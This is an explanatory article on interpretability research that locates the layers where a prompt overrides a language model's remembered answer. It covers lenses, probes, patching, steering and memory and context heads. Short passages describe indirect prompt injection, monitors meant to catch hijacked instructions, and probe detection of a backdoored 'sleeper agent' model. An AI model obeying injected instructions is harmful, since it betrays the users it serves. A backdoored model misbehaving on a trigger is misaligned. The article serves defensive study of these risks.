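# Where in a language model context overrides the default reading of an instruction

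## What is an override, and how can its layer be found?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In training, it learns facts, the usual meanings of words and, if it is a model for conversation, habits about whose instructions to follow. The prompt, which is the text the model then receives, can contradict any of these. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" to study such contradictions. A capable model answers Paris when given only the question, but may answer Paris or London when given both sentences.

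The default reading is what the model would answer or do without the contested context. In this example, it is Paris. If the added sentence changes the answer from Paris to London, that change is an override. Researchers call the contradiction a knowledge conflict. A conflict doesn't always cause an override, since the model can receive the false sentence and still answer Paris.

Both terms also apply to other cases. When a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, the default reading is the old meaning. When a company tells its chatbot to answer only in English and a customer asks for French, the default reading is whatever priority the model usually gives the company. A web page that the model is summarising may also contain an instruction to do something else, in which case an override is a successful attack. If all these overrides happened at a similar stage of the computation, a monitor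 could watch that stage and catch a hijacked instruction before the model acts on it.

### Layers, attention and the last token

Almost all current assistants are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar steps called layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers: 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 80 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer as an addition. Without a normalisation step that they also omit, it is

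hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feed-forwardₗ

Each token position has a hidden state at layer ℓ, the vector hₗ. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For the current position, each head assigns a weight to every position up to that point and copies a weighted mix of information from them. Information about the word "London" in the first sentence can reach the end of the question only through these heads. The feed-forward block (many papers call it an MLP) works on each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform that information and retrieve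 facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last prompt token by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. The first token of the answer therefore comes from this position, and many experiments measure only there. Doing so sensibly saves effort, but it can miss computation at earlier tokens, such as those for "London" or "France".

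To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers. This relative depth is 0.5 for both layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80. It makes two models easy to plot on one chart, but they may be doing different things at the same relative depth.

### Chat roles and prompt injection

The model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers separating the speakers. The system prompt contains the application developer's instructions. User messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. Tool output is text that a program fetched for the model, such as a search result, a file or a web page.

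Developers intend these roles to form an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such a "chain of command", in which each instruction has an authority level and the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. The revised rules, reviewed by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, rank untrusted text lowest, below platform, developer, user and guideline. But an ordinary transformer processes every token through the same layers, whoever wrote it. It follows the ranking only because it was trained to, so text in the prompt can override it.

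Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted source, written to make the model follow the instructions it contains. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, covers it. In a summary by Cisco, an injection is direct when the adversary supplies the input and indirect when the input arrives through a third-party channel. A document or a tool's output is such a channel. Indirect injection is the harder case for the user, who may never see the injected text.

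### Readable, chosen, written out

Suppose the model answers London. The layer at which the override happened could then refer to any of three events. First, the information becomes readable, so that from some layer on, an observer could tell from the hidden state that the prompt names London or that it contradicts the model's memory. Second, the internal state settles which answer will win. Third, the token "London" gains a high score in the residual stream, and the output step would produce it.

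These events can happen at different layers. Minder and colleagues reason that a model able to follow either source must recall the remembered answer, extract the answer in the prompt and select between them, though not necessarily in that order. A model might add both city names to the residual stream and later suppress one, or it might select the prompt early and retrieve London only afterwards. The second pattern fits what Minder and colleagues measured in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on this task, which makes the choice in layers 12 to 16, while London stays improbable until after layer 24. A monitor that relied on detecting the word "London" in that model would react about eight layers after the choice.

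With injected instructions, it matters in practice that information can be readable from the hidden state without determining what the model chooses. The hidden state may show early on that a web page contains an order, whether or not the model goes on to obey it. A detector for the presence of an injection therefore does not necessarily detect whether the injection succeeds, or vice versa.

### Reading hidden states as words

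The simplest instrument for watching an answer take shape is the logit lens. It applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from the middle of the stack, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write it as

logitsₗ = W · LayerNorm(hₗ)

where W is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the normalisation that comes before it. Applied at every layer to the France prompt, the lens yields a ranking of candidate words per layer, and a researcher can see whether Paris leads for a while and where London overtakes it.

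The logit lens is thus a tool for finding the layer where the writing out happens, but it is weak evidence about the other two events. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word. The lens also assumes that middle layers store information in the format that the output step uses. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption fails badly for some models of the time. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

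Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer before applying the output step:

tuned lensₗ(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training chooses the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the readings far less noisy, but it also biases them toward the final output. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does, so it may show London at a layer where the model has not yet written it out.

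Patchscopes uses the model itself to translate a hidden state into words. The researcher copies the hidden state from one run and inserts it into a second prompt, which is designed to make the model name what the vector represents. This prompt might list a few words, each followed by its own repetition, and end with a placeholder where the vector goes. Minder and colleagues used a version of this method to trace the probabilities of the two answers through the layers. The method's weakness is that an inserted vector can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the description may then lose or distort part of the vector's content.

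A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state would change the final layer on average, and so which words the state makes more likely. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the depth. Earlier readings were noise, and later ones just matched the output. Comparisons of depth therefore need caution, because the layer at which a concept is first detected depends partly on where the lens starts to give useful readings.

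### Probes

Lenses can only show words. A probe can look for any property that a researcher is able to label, such as "this prompt contains a false statement" or "this token came from the user". It is a small classifier trained on hidden states, and in the linear case its formula is

ŷ = g(W·hₗ + b)

The vector hₗ is the hidden state, and training sets the weights W and the offset b. The function g turns the raw result into a prediction, such as a probability between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single direction, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it. Fitting one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

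The labels determine what such a curve measures. A probe that separates France prompts with the false sentence from France prompts without it detects a conflict. To predict an override, the probe has to separate prompts that the model completes with "London" from those it completes with "Paris", when all of them contain the false sentence. Even then, it may rely on an accidental difference between the two sets. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. The gap between the two probes' accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how much of the first probe's success comes from the hidden states and how much from its capacity to memorise.

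Many studies grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly drawn positive case higher than a randomly drawn negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) examined a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaves only when a trigger appears in its input. They took the average hidden state for prompts in which the assistant says yes to doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for prompts in which it says no, and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. The AUROC for spotting triggered inputs exceeded 0.99, although the prompts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain this by the distance between triggered and ordinary hidden states, which is so large that many directions would separate them. The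 direction is therefore useful for detection but is weak evidence about the mechanism.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that early probing researchers assumed a model uses the information a probe finds. Testing this assumption requires intervening on the model, because probing only involves observing it.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run to see how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the source prompt and saves the internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the destination prompt and overwrites one value, such as the attention output at layer 14, with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards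 the source prompt's answer, the value at layer 14 carries information relevant to the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer gives a map of causal effects.

Which layers an experiment finds depends on which two prompts it compares. To locate the choice between the context and the remembered answer, Minder and colleagues kept the false sentence and the question fixed and changed only an added instruction, which told the model either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. To locate the remembered answer, they told the model to ignore the context and changed France to Italy in the question. To locate the answer in the prompt, they told it to listen only to the context and changed London to Rome in the false sentence. The three experiments use nearly the same text, but they can find different layers without contradicting one another because each locates something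 different.

Copying values from a run that answers London into a run that answers Paris tests whether those values are sufficient for an override, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Suppose two attention heads both carry London and either is enough. Disabling one then changes nothing, so testing the heads one at a time for necessity would miss both. If the override instead requires both heads, restoring only one has no effect, so testing them one at a time for sufficiency would miss both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of altering the prompt can lead to different interpretations.

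Patching the last token is also limited at early layers, because it replaces only one vector and leaves the word "London" earlier in the prompt, where later heads can still attend to it. An early patch can therefore have no effect even if relevant processing happens in early layers at other positions.

Ablation is less precise than patching. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the model's behavior changes. In 2023, Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 28-layer model, examples with wrong labels. Ablating the attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy from 37 to 48 percent, whereas ablating the feed-forward blocks there raised it only to 38 percent. Such a result links an effect to a group of components but doesn't show which of their contributions mattered, because ablation removes all of them at once. Ablation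 can also understate a component's importance, because some models contain backup heads that become active when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Steering works with a direction instead of a component. In its additive form,

hₗ′ = hₗ + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common recipe for v is the average hidden state over runs with one behaviour, such as answering London, minus the average over runs with the other. A variant first removes whatever the hidden state already contains along v and then sets a fixed value. If the answer changes reliably and the text stays coherent, the direction influences the behaviour at that layer. But Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector may disturb several features at once or reach its effect by a route that the model does not normally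 take. Successful steering at layer 16 shows that layer 16 is a place from which one can change the outcome, which is a weaker claim than that the model makes its choice there.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

The residual stream makes probes work but also makes them misleading. Layers add to the stream, so information that an early layer wrote can remain readable to the end even if no later layer uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that is merely represented from information that downstream computation uses.

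*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe distinguished spatial navigation problems from logic problems with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, while the causal effect under study was concentrated around layer 5. The two kinds of problem differ in wording from the first token, so this accuracy at every layer is unsurprising, but it doesn't show where the effect occurs.

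Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, measured the gap between reading and use directly. In their dialogues, Llama-3.3-70B had to infer how expert its conversation partner was, from the partner's manner alone. A probe read the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. The two authors then inserted the difference between an expert and a novice partner at various layers and measured how much of it arrived at the last layer:

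E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Each p is the probability that a last-layer probe assigns to the source dialogue's level, so E is 0 if none of the patched information reaches the last layer and 1 if all of it does. E was 0.01 for a patch at layer 8 and 0.86 for one at layer 36. Some rise with depth is expected, because a later patch leaves fewer layers to undo it and a patch at the last layer scores 1 by construction. The near-zero value at layer 8, where the level is most readable, is therefore more informative than the rise. A comparison of final hidden states that used no probe also placed the transition in the same region. The evidence comes from one model and 28 artificial dialogues.

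Within a single layer, the features a probe reads can also differ from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, splitting the hidden state at layer 20 into thousands of features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. A monitor built on such a probe could start or stop signalling a problem while the model's behaviour stays the same.

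Conversely, a layer may affect the output even when a probe finds nothing there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer positions changes the count, although probes recover little about the count from those positions.

Intervention results need the same careful interpretation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. Nesting depth could be read from the residual stream, but removing it had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further tests on the inputs to the attention computation showed that the depth signal does help to steer that link. An ablation with no effect therefore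 shows that a model can manage without a signal, but not whether it ordinarily uses it.

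## Which parts of the network carry the remembered answer and the answer in the prompt?

In the France prompt, the model can copy "London" from an earlier token, but it has to supply "Paris" from training. From 2023 on, researchers used attribution, ablation and patching to find the components that bring each city to the last token. The first studies found a few attention heads that seemed to carry the answer mainly from one source. Later work confirmed some of these results but found other heads that promote the remembered answer in one prompt and the answer from the context in another.

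### The first memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with the capitals of other countries. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They tested two series of models: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, which consists of open research models with public training data. The models gave the remembered capital more often for countries that occur frequently in the training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

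To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much that head directly adds to the score of each word. The difference

logit(remembered city) − logit(city in the prompt)

is positive for a head that promotes memory and negative for one that promotes the context. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, the most effective memory head was in layer 15 and the most effective context head in layer 19.

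Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers naming the prompt's city from 26 to 86 percent and cut the share of remembered answers from 43 to 4 percent. Because the factor is negative, the head now makes the remembered city less likely. The result shows how far changing the head can shift the answers, which may be more than the head contributes in normal use. Amplifying the same head had a smaller effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50 percent.

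This head is also narrower than its name suggests, since its main output directions correspond to geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to COUNTERFACT, a dataset of false statements on many subjects, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more invalid answers.

### Heads that suppress the copied word

An attention head can also favour the remembered answer without retrieving it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave the 12-layer GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer in 96 percent of 10,000 cases. Using the logit lens, they found almost no competition between "Apple" and "Google" in the first five layers. After that, "Google" scored higher, mostly because of the attention blocks.

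Several heads in layers 7 and 9 copied "Google" to the last token. Two heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, made up about 70 percent of the contributions favoring "Apple" over "Google". They did this by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, rather than by reading "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple". Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1 to 0.7 percent, while multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised it to 50 percent. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, the same increase in attention for three heads in layers 17, 20 and 21 raised the share from 30 to 50 percent.

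Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that for nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer wasn't the model's top prediction even without the false sentence, so there was no clear default reading to override. After they filtered the data, the main results held in both models. But more than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles and electronics, whose names often contain the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model can get the true answer from the prompt. Boosting the two heads made true answers the majority in only three subject categories. Rewriting the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small from 5 to 50 percent, about as much as boosting the heads had.

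The result was also weaker in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, where Dotsinski and colleagues found one clear context head, in layer 27 of 32. Disabling it, or boosting the two strongest heads that favor the remembered answer fivefold, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. They leave open whether more heads are involved in this model or whether the logit lens misses the important ones.

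### Where the two answers meet

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1,200 heads) and GPT-J produce an answer by zeroing attention and feed-forward outputs in groups of neighbouring layers. Early feed-forward blocks mattered for processing the words of the prompt, and middle and late attention blocks mattered for carrying information to the last token. In GPT-2 XL, the attention blocks delivered the answer mainly in layers 24 to 48.

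Next, they blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The last token first received information about the relation ("capital of"), then about the country in the question, and received an answer only in the middle to late layers. In prompts where the model gave the remembered capital, blocking attention to the false city made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore contributes to both answers, since it gives the model a city to copy and a country name that helps it recall the capital.

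To label single heads, Jin and colleagues estimated how sensitive an answer is to each head's output h:

I(h) = E |hᵀ · ∂L/∂h|

Here L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and E is the average over prompts. A head's memory score is I for the remembered answer minus I for the prompt's answer, measured on prompts where the model follows memory. Its context score is I for the prompt's answer minus I for the remembered answer, measured on prompts where the model follows the context. Jin and colleagues called the top 5 percent of heads on each score the memory heads and the context heads, which gives 60 heads per group in GPT-2 XL. When decoded into words, the outputs of the memory heads mostly gave the remembered answer, and those of the context heads mostly gave the prompt's answer. Jin and colleagues concluded that the conflict arises where these outputs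 merge at the last token, and that the two groups may be mutually exclusive.

The PH3 method builds on this finding. It ranks attention heads by path patching, which changes one head while holding the others fixed, and then prunes the heads that favour the unwanted source by setting them to zero. Across eight models, pruning heads that favour the prompt raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and pruning heads that favour memory raised the average share of prompt answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for other questions, though less well. In GPT-2 XL, pruning them raised remembered answers from 59 to 98 percent for capitals and from 42 to 74 percent for official languages.

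A model can attend to the prompt even when the prompt does not override its remembered answer. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the correct capital 97.6 percent of the time, and it copied the name from the true sentence instead of retrieving it from memory.

A comparison of architectures supports the idea that attention is central to carrying the prompt's answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in 31-line texts and tested nine attention models and five state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running state instead of attending back to it. On average, the attention models repeated the false fact in 91.1 percent of cases and the state-space models in 52.9 percent. The study provides much less evidence about remembered answers, because its two 2.8-billion-parameter models each answered only 3 of 200 questions correctly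 without context, too few to reveal a difference.

### Heads that change sides

Jin and colleagues identified their attention heads using a single kind of conflict, one false sentence in a fixed template. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) uses a more varied dataset, ParaConflict, which covers six kinds of fact, including capitals, athletes' sports and book authors. Each question appears without false context, with one false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph of invented evidence.

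In a Gemma model with 26 layers, Li and colleagues zeroed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both in each layer. Nearly every removal made the remembered answer less likely without false context and more likely with the coherent paragraph. Removing a block made the remembered answer more likely in all three versions for only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block, and removing a whole layer never did.

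Removing a single head could also have opposite effects with a single false sentence and with the paragraph. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after the single sentence. Removing head 3 of layer 9 raised that probability by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The effect of removing a head in layer 13 also reversed, while the effects for heads in layers 8 and 15 kept their direction. The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would be a memory head by Jin and colleagues' definition.

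The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With the paragraph in place, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to a head's function depending on the residual stream it receives. Removing an early head changes the input of every later one, so a label assigned to a head in the intact model may no longer apply.

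They show how this can happen in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. It has to recall facts about a subject and also copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The second head can do both jobs. If a prompt calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer when

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the copied word otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the stored fact. Suppose copying dominates, so that both heads look like context heads. Removing the first head destroys the ability to copy, and the second then only recalls facts. Removing the second as well, because of its old label, throws away the remembered answer.

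Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), avoids this problem. It saves the outputs of selected heads in a first, undisturbed run and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. In Gemma, JuICE raised average accuracy with the misleading paragraph from 0.2 to 73.4 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for PH3. In Llama-2-7B, the two methods were about equal after a single false sentence (82.5 percent for JuICE and 82.0 for PH3), but JuICE did much better after the paragraph (83.0 versus 54.5 percent). PH3's pruning thus worked well on the kind of conflict used to select the heads, but much less well on a more persuasive one.

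### What decides which answer wins

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the capital-city experiment of Yu and colleagues on 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added the other ParaConflict facts. Larger models again tended to give the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. This is partly because small models recall fewer facts. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no book authors even without a conflict, so they had no remembered answer to compete with the one in the prompt.

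The effect of frequency was less general, appearing clearly in 17 of the 31 models and vanishing in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports it in all five models tested, with each unit increase in log-popularity lowering the odds of following the prompt by 31 to 40 percent. That study made the remembered answer explicit before or alongside the conflicting text, which may explain some of the difference. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models may have been trained on so much text that they store even rare facts firmly, or that general word counts are a poor estimate of what their training data contained.

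Wording had a much larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the usual question-and-answer format, but gave it 95 percent of the time when the question was reworded as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". When the false sentence appeared twice instead of once, every Pythia model gave the answer in the prompt between 85 and 97 percent of the time. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised that rate from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral model. The effect of training after the initial phase also varied. On average, it reduced remembered answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and increased them by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. All tests used plain text without chat markers, so the figures for conversational models may differ in ordinary use.

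These results limit what a list of heads can explain, though they don't identify any heads. Adding "Of course" doesn't change the weights, so a ranking of heads made under one wording may describe that wording more than the model. The coherent paragraph had a more consistent effect than the other changes, increasing reliance on the prompt in all 31 models. Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues also found that in every model family, the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

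### When the conflict becomes readable

Probes can detect a conflict before either answer shows up as a word. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to tell the two cases apart at the last token. Accuracy rose from about layer 8 and peaked at 90 percent at layers 13 and 14. Llama-2-7B gave a similar curve. The training and test questions did not overlap, but replacing a name in a passage can make the text awkward, and the probe may partly detect that instead of a contradiction with memory.

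A second probe used only contradictory passages and predicted which source the model would follow. Its accuracy rose gradually from the first layer and peaked around layers 16 and 17. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. The order of the peaks is consistent with this but does not prove it, since familiarity with the subject could also help predict the answer. From layers 20 to 30, the values in the hidden states were distributed more unevenly when the model followed the passage than when it followed memory.

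In the later layers, the conflict probe's accuracy declined, especially on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The group's follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), takes this to mean that those blocks no longer add conflict information to the residual stream. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), the follow-up's method also splits hidden states into features, finds those associated with memory or the prompt, and changes them to push the model towards either source. Minder and colleagues achieved a similar effect with a single direction in one layer.

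Together, the experiments on Llama models of this size suggest a sequence. The conflict is easiest to detect at layers 13 and 14, and the chosen source at layers 16 and 17. Dotsinski and colleagues saw little direct contribution to either answer word before about layer 23. The prompts and model versions differ, so the gaps between these layers are approximate.

### Conflicts within memory

A model can also learn two contradictory facts in training, in which case the prompt doesn't favour either. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by writing biographies of 2,000 invented people and giving half of them a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. They continued training GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on these texts, and trained comparison models on the same texts without the contradictions.

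At each layer, the researchers measured the entropy of the next-word prediction, which is low when one word is a clear favourite. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell equally in the model with contradictory memories and the comparison model until layer 40 of 48, then rose in the first and kept falling in the second. In the other three models, the two versions also diverged only in the final few layers. Patching attention layers was also most effective at switching the answer late in the network, at layer 43 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 14 of 16 in Llama, 28 of 32 in OPT and 33 of 36 in Qwen3.

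In GPT-2 XL, this happens later than in the conflict between prompt and memory, where Jin and colleagues found that attention delivers answers from layer 24 on. The difference may arise because London and France occupy different positions in a prompt, so attention can favour one over the other, whereas two memories about the same person share the same cue. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, and patching the last token favours late layers anyway.

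Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that deal with conflicts in general. In each model, 5 to 27 heads ranked among the strongest contributors in at least half of the cases. Patching them switched 5 to 52 percent of answers about invented people but only 3 to 29 percent of answers about real-world facts. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer, though they note that a finer search might find a shared circuit.

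### Do fixed context heads exist?

The evidence is against the existence of context heads, if the term means heads that carry the prompt's answer whatever the prompt looks like. Li and colleagues found that influential heads reversed their effect when a paragraph replaced a sentence, and Dotsinski and colleagues found that the important heads changed with the subject. Some heads are still reliable across the conditions tested so far. JuICE selects only heads whose effect keeps the same direction in all three versions of a question, and it finds enough of them to work. The heads that Li and colleagues selected with four examples about capitals also worked for the other five kinds of fact. But researchers have to find such heads anew for each model, and they can't assume that a head carries only the remembered answer or only the prompt's answer.

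Their depths vary as well:

| Study | Model and number of layers | What the study located | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b, 24 | Memory head; context head | 15; 19 | 0.63; 0.79 |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 | Memory head; context head | 35; 25 | 0.73; 0.52 |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | Heads that suppress the copied word | 10 and 11 | 0.83–0.92 |
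| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, 32 | Heads that suppress the copied word | 17 to 21 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 | Attention delivering either answer | 24 to 48 | 0.50–1.00 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma, 26 | Four influential heads | 8 to 15 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 32 | Conflict most readable; chosen source most readable | 13–14; 16–17 | 0.41–0.44; 0.50–0.53 |
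| Pham and colleagues | Four models, 16 to 48 | Best layer to patch for conflicts within memory | 14 to 43 | 0.88–0.92 |

Most of the heads lie in the second half of the network, but their order varies by model. The memory head comes before the context head in Pythia-1.4b and after it in GPT-2 XL. The depth at which heads are found also depends on the method. Yu and Ortu measured a head's direct contribution to the score of an answer word, which favours late heads. Li and colleagues measured how the final answer changes when a head is removed, which also captures heads that act through later layers. They found strong effects as early as layer 8 of 26.

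## Is there a switch that decides between memory and prompt?

The model could answer with whichever city gets the higher score from the heads that bring Paris and London to the last token. Alternatively, an earlier part of the model could determine whether to use memory or the prompt, and later layers would then fetch the answer from that source. Minder and colleagues looked for this second mechanism, which they call a knob, in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found a single direction in the hidden state that works like one, at least when the prompt directly contradicts memory.

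### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

To isolate the choice, Minder and colleagues used pairs of France prompts that differ only in the instruction to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Their measure counts a pair only if the model answers Paris to the first prompt and London to the second:

pair accuracy = (pairs with both answers correct) / (all pairs)

A model that always copies from the prompt gets half of the individual answers right, but its pair accuracy is 0.

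Most of the questions came from BaseFakepedia, a dataset that covers 23 kinds of fact and supports each false claim with a paragraph of invented detail. The researchers fine-tuned the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it would reliably follow both instructions. Ten worked examples in the prompt were almost as effective on questions of the same kind, but much less effective on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning.

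### Searching through 32 layers

The search patches only attention outputs at the last token, copying them from the run with one instruction (the source) into the run with the other (the target). Testing every combination of 32 layers would take more than four billion runs, so the search starts from the bottom of the stack and adds layers until Patchscopes gives the source's answer a probability of at least 0.88 somewhere in the model. It then drops layers from the bottom for as long as the answer stays that likely. If a later layer lowers the answer's probability again, the search patches that layer too.

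In the fine-tuned Llama model, copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from the "ignore" run was enough to change the answer from London to Paris, and copying them in the other direction changed Paris to London. These layers could be carrying either the choice between memory and prompt or the answer itself. The first explanation fits London better, because London stays improbable until after layer 24.

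For Paris, the evidence is less clear. Minder and colleagues changed the country in the question to see where the remembered answer enters, and found that it enters mainly through attention layers 13 to 18 and layer 24. Most of the layers that switch the choice are in this range, so patching them from the "ignore" run may bring in part of the remembered answer along with the choice.

The layers after 23 were enough to bring in the prompt's answer. Patching failed for both answers when it left out layer 24, which suggests that this layer reads the choice and loads the matching answer. The feed-forward blocks at the last token seem to matter less. Patching all of them raised the remembered answer's probability to at most 54 percent, compared with 86 percent at the same layer after patching seven attention layers.

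### One direction at layer 16

If layers 12 to 16 write a choice into the residual stream, the hidden state after layer 16 should contain it. Minder and colleagues assumed that the choice takes up a single direction in this 4,096-dimensional space and described the direction by a vector u of length 1. The matrix P = uuᵀ then extracts the part of a hidden state that lies along u, and I − P (where I is the identity matrix) keeps everything else. This allowed them to combine two runs:

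h̃ = (I − P) · h_target + P · h_source

Suppose the target prompt contains an instruction to use the context and the source prompt contains one to ignore it. The patched state h̃ is the target run's state with its position along u replaced by the source run's. Training adjusted only u, not the model's weights, to make the model give the source prompt's answer, here Paris.

A direction that carries the choice should also work without a second run. The researchers therefore deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the position along u by hand:

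h̃ = (I − P) · h + c · u

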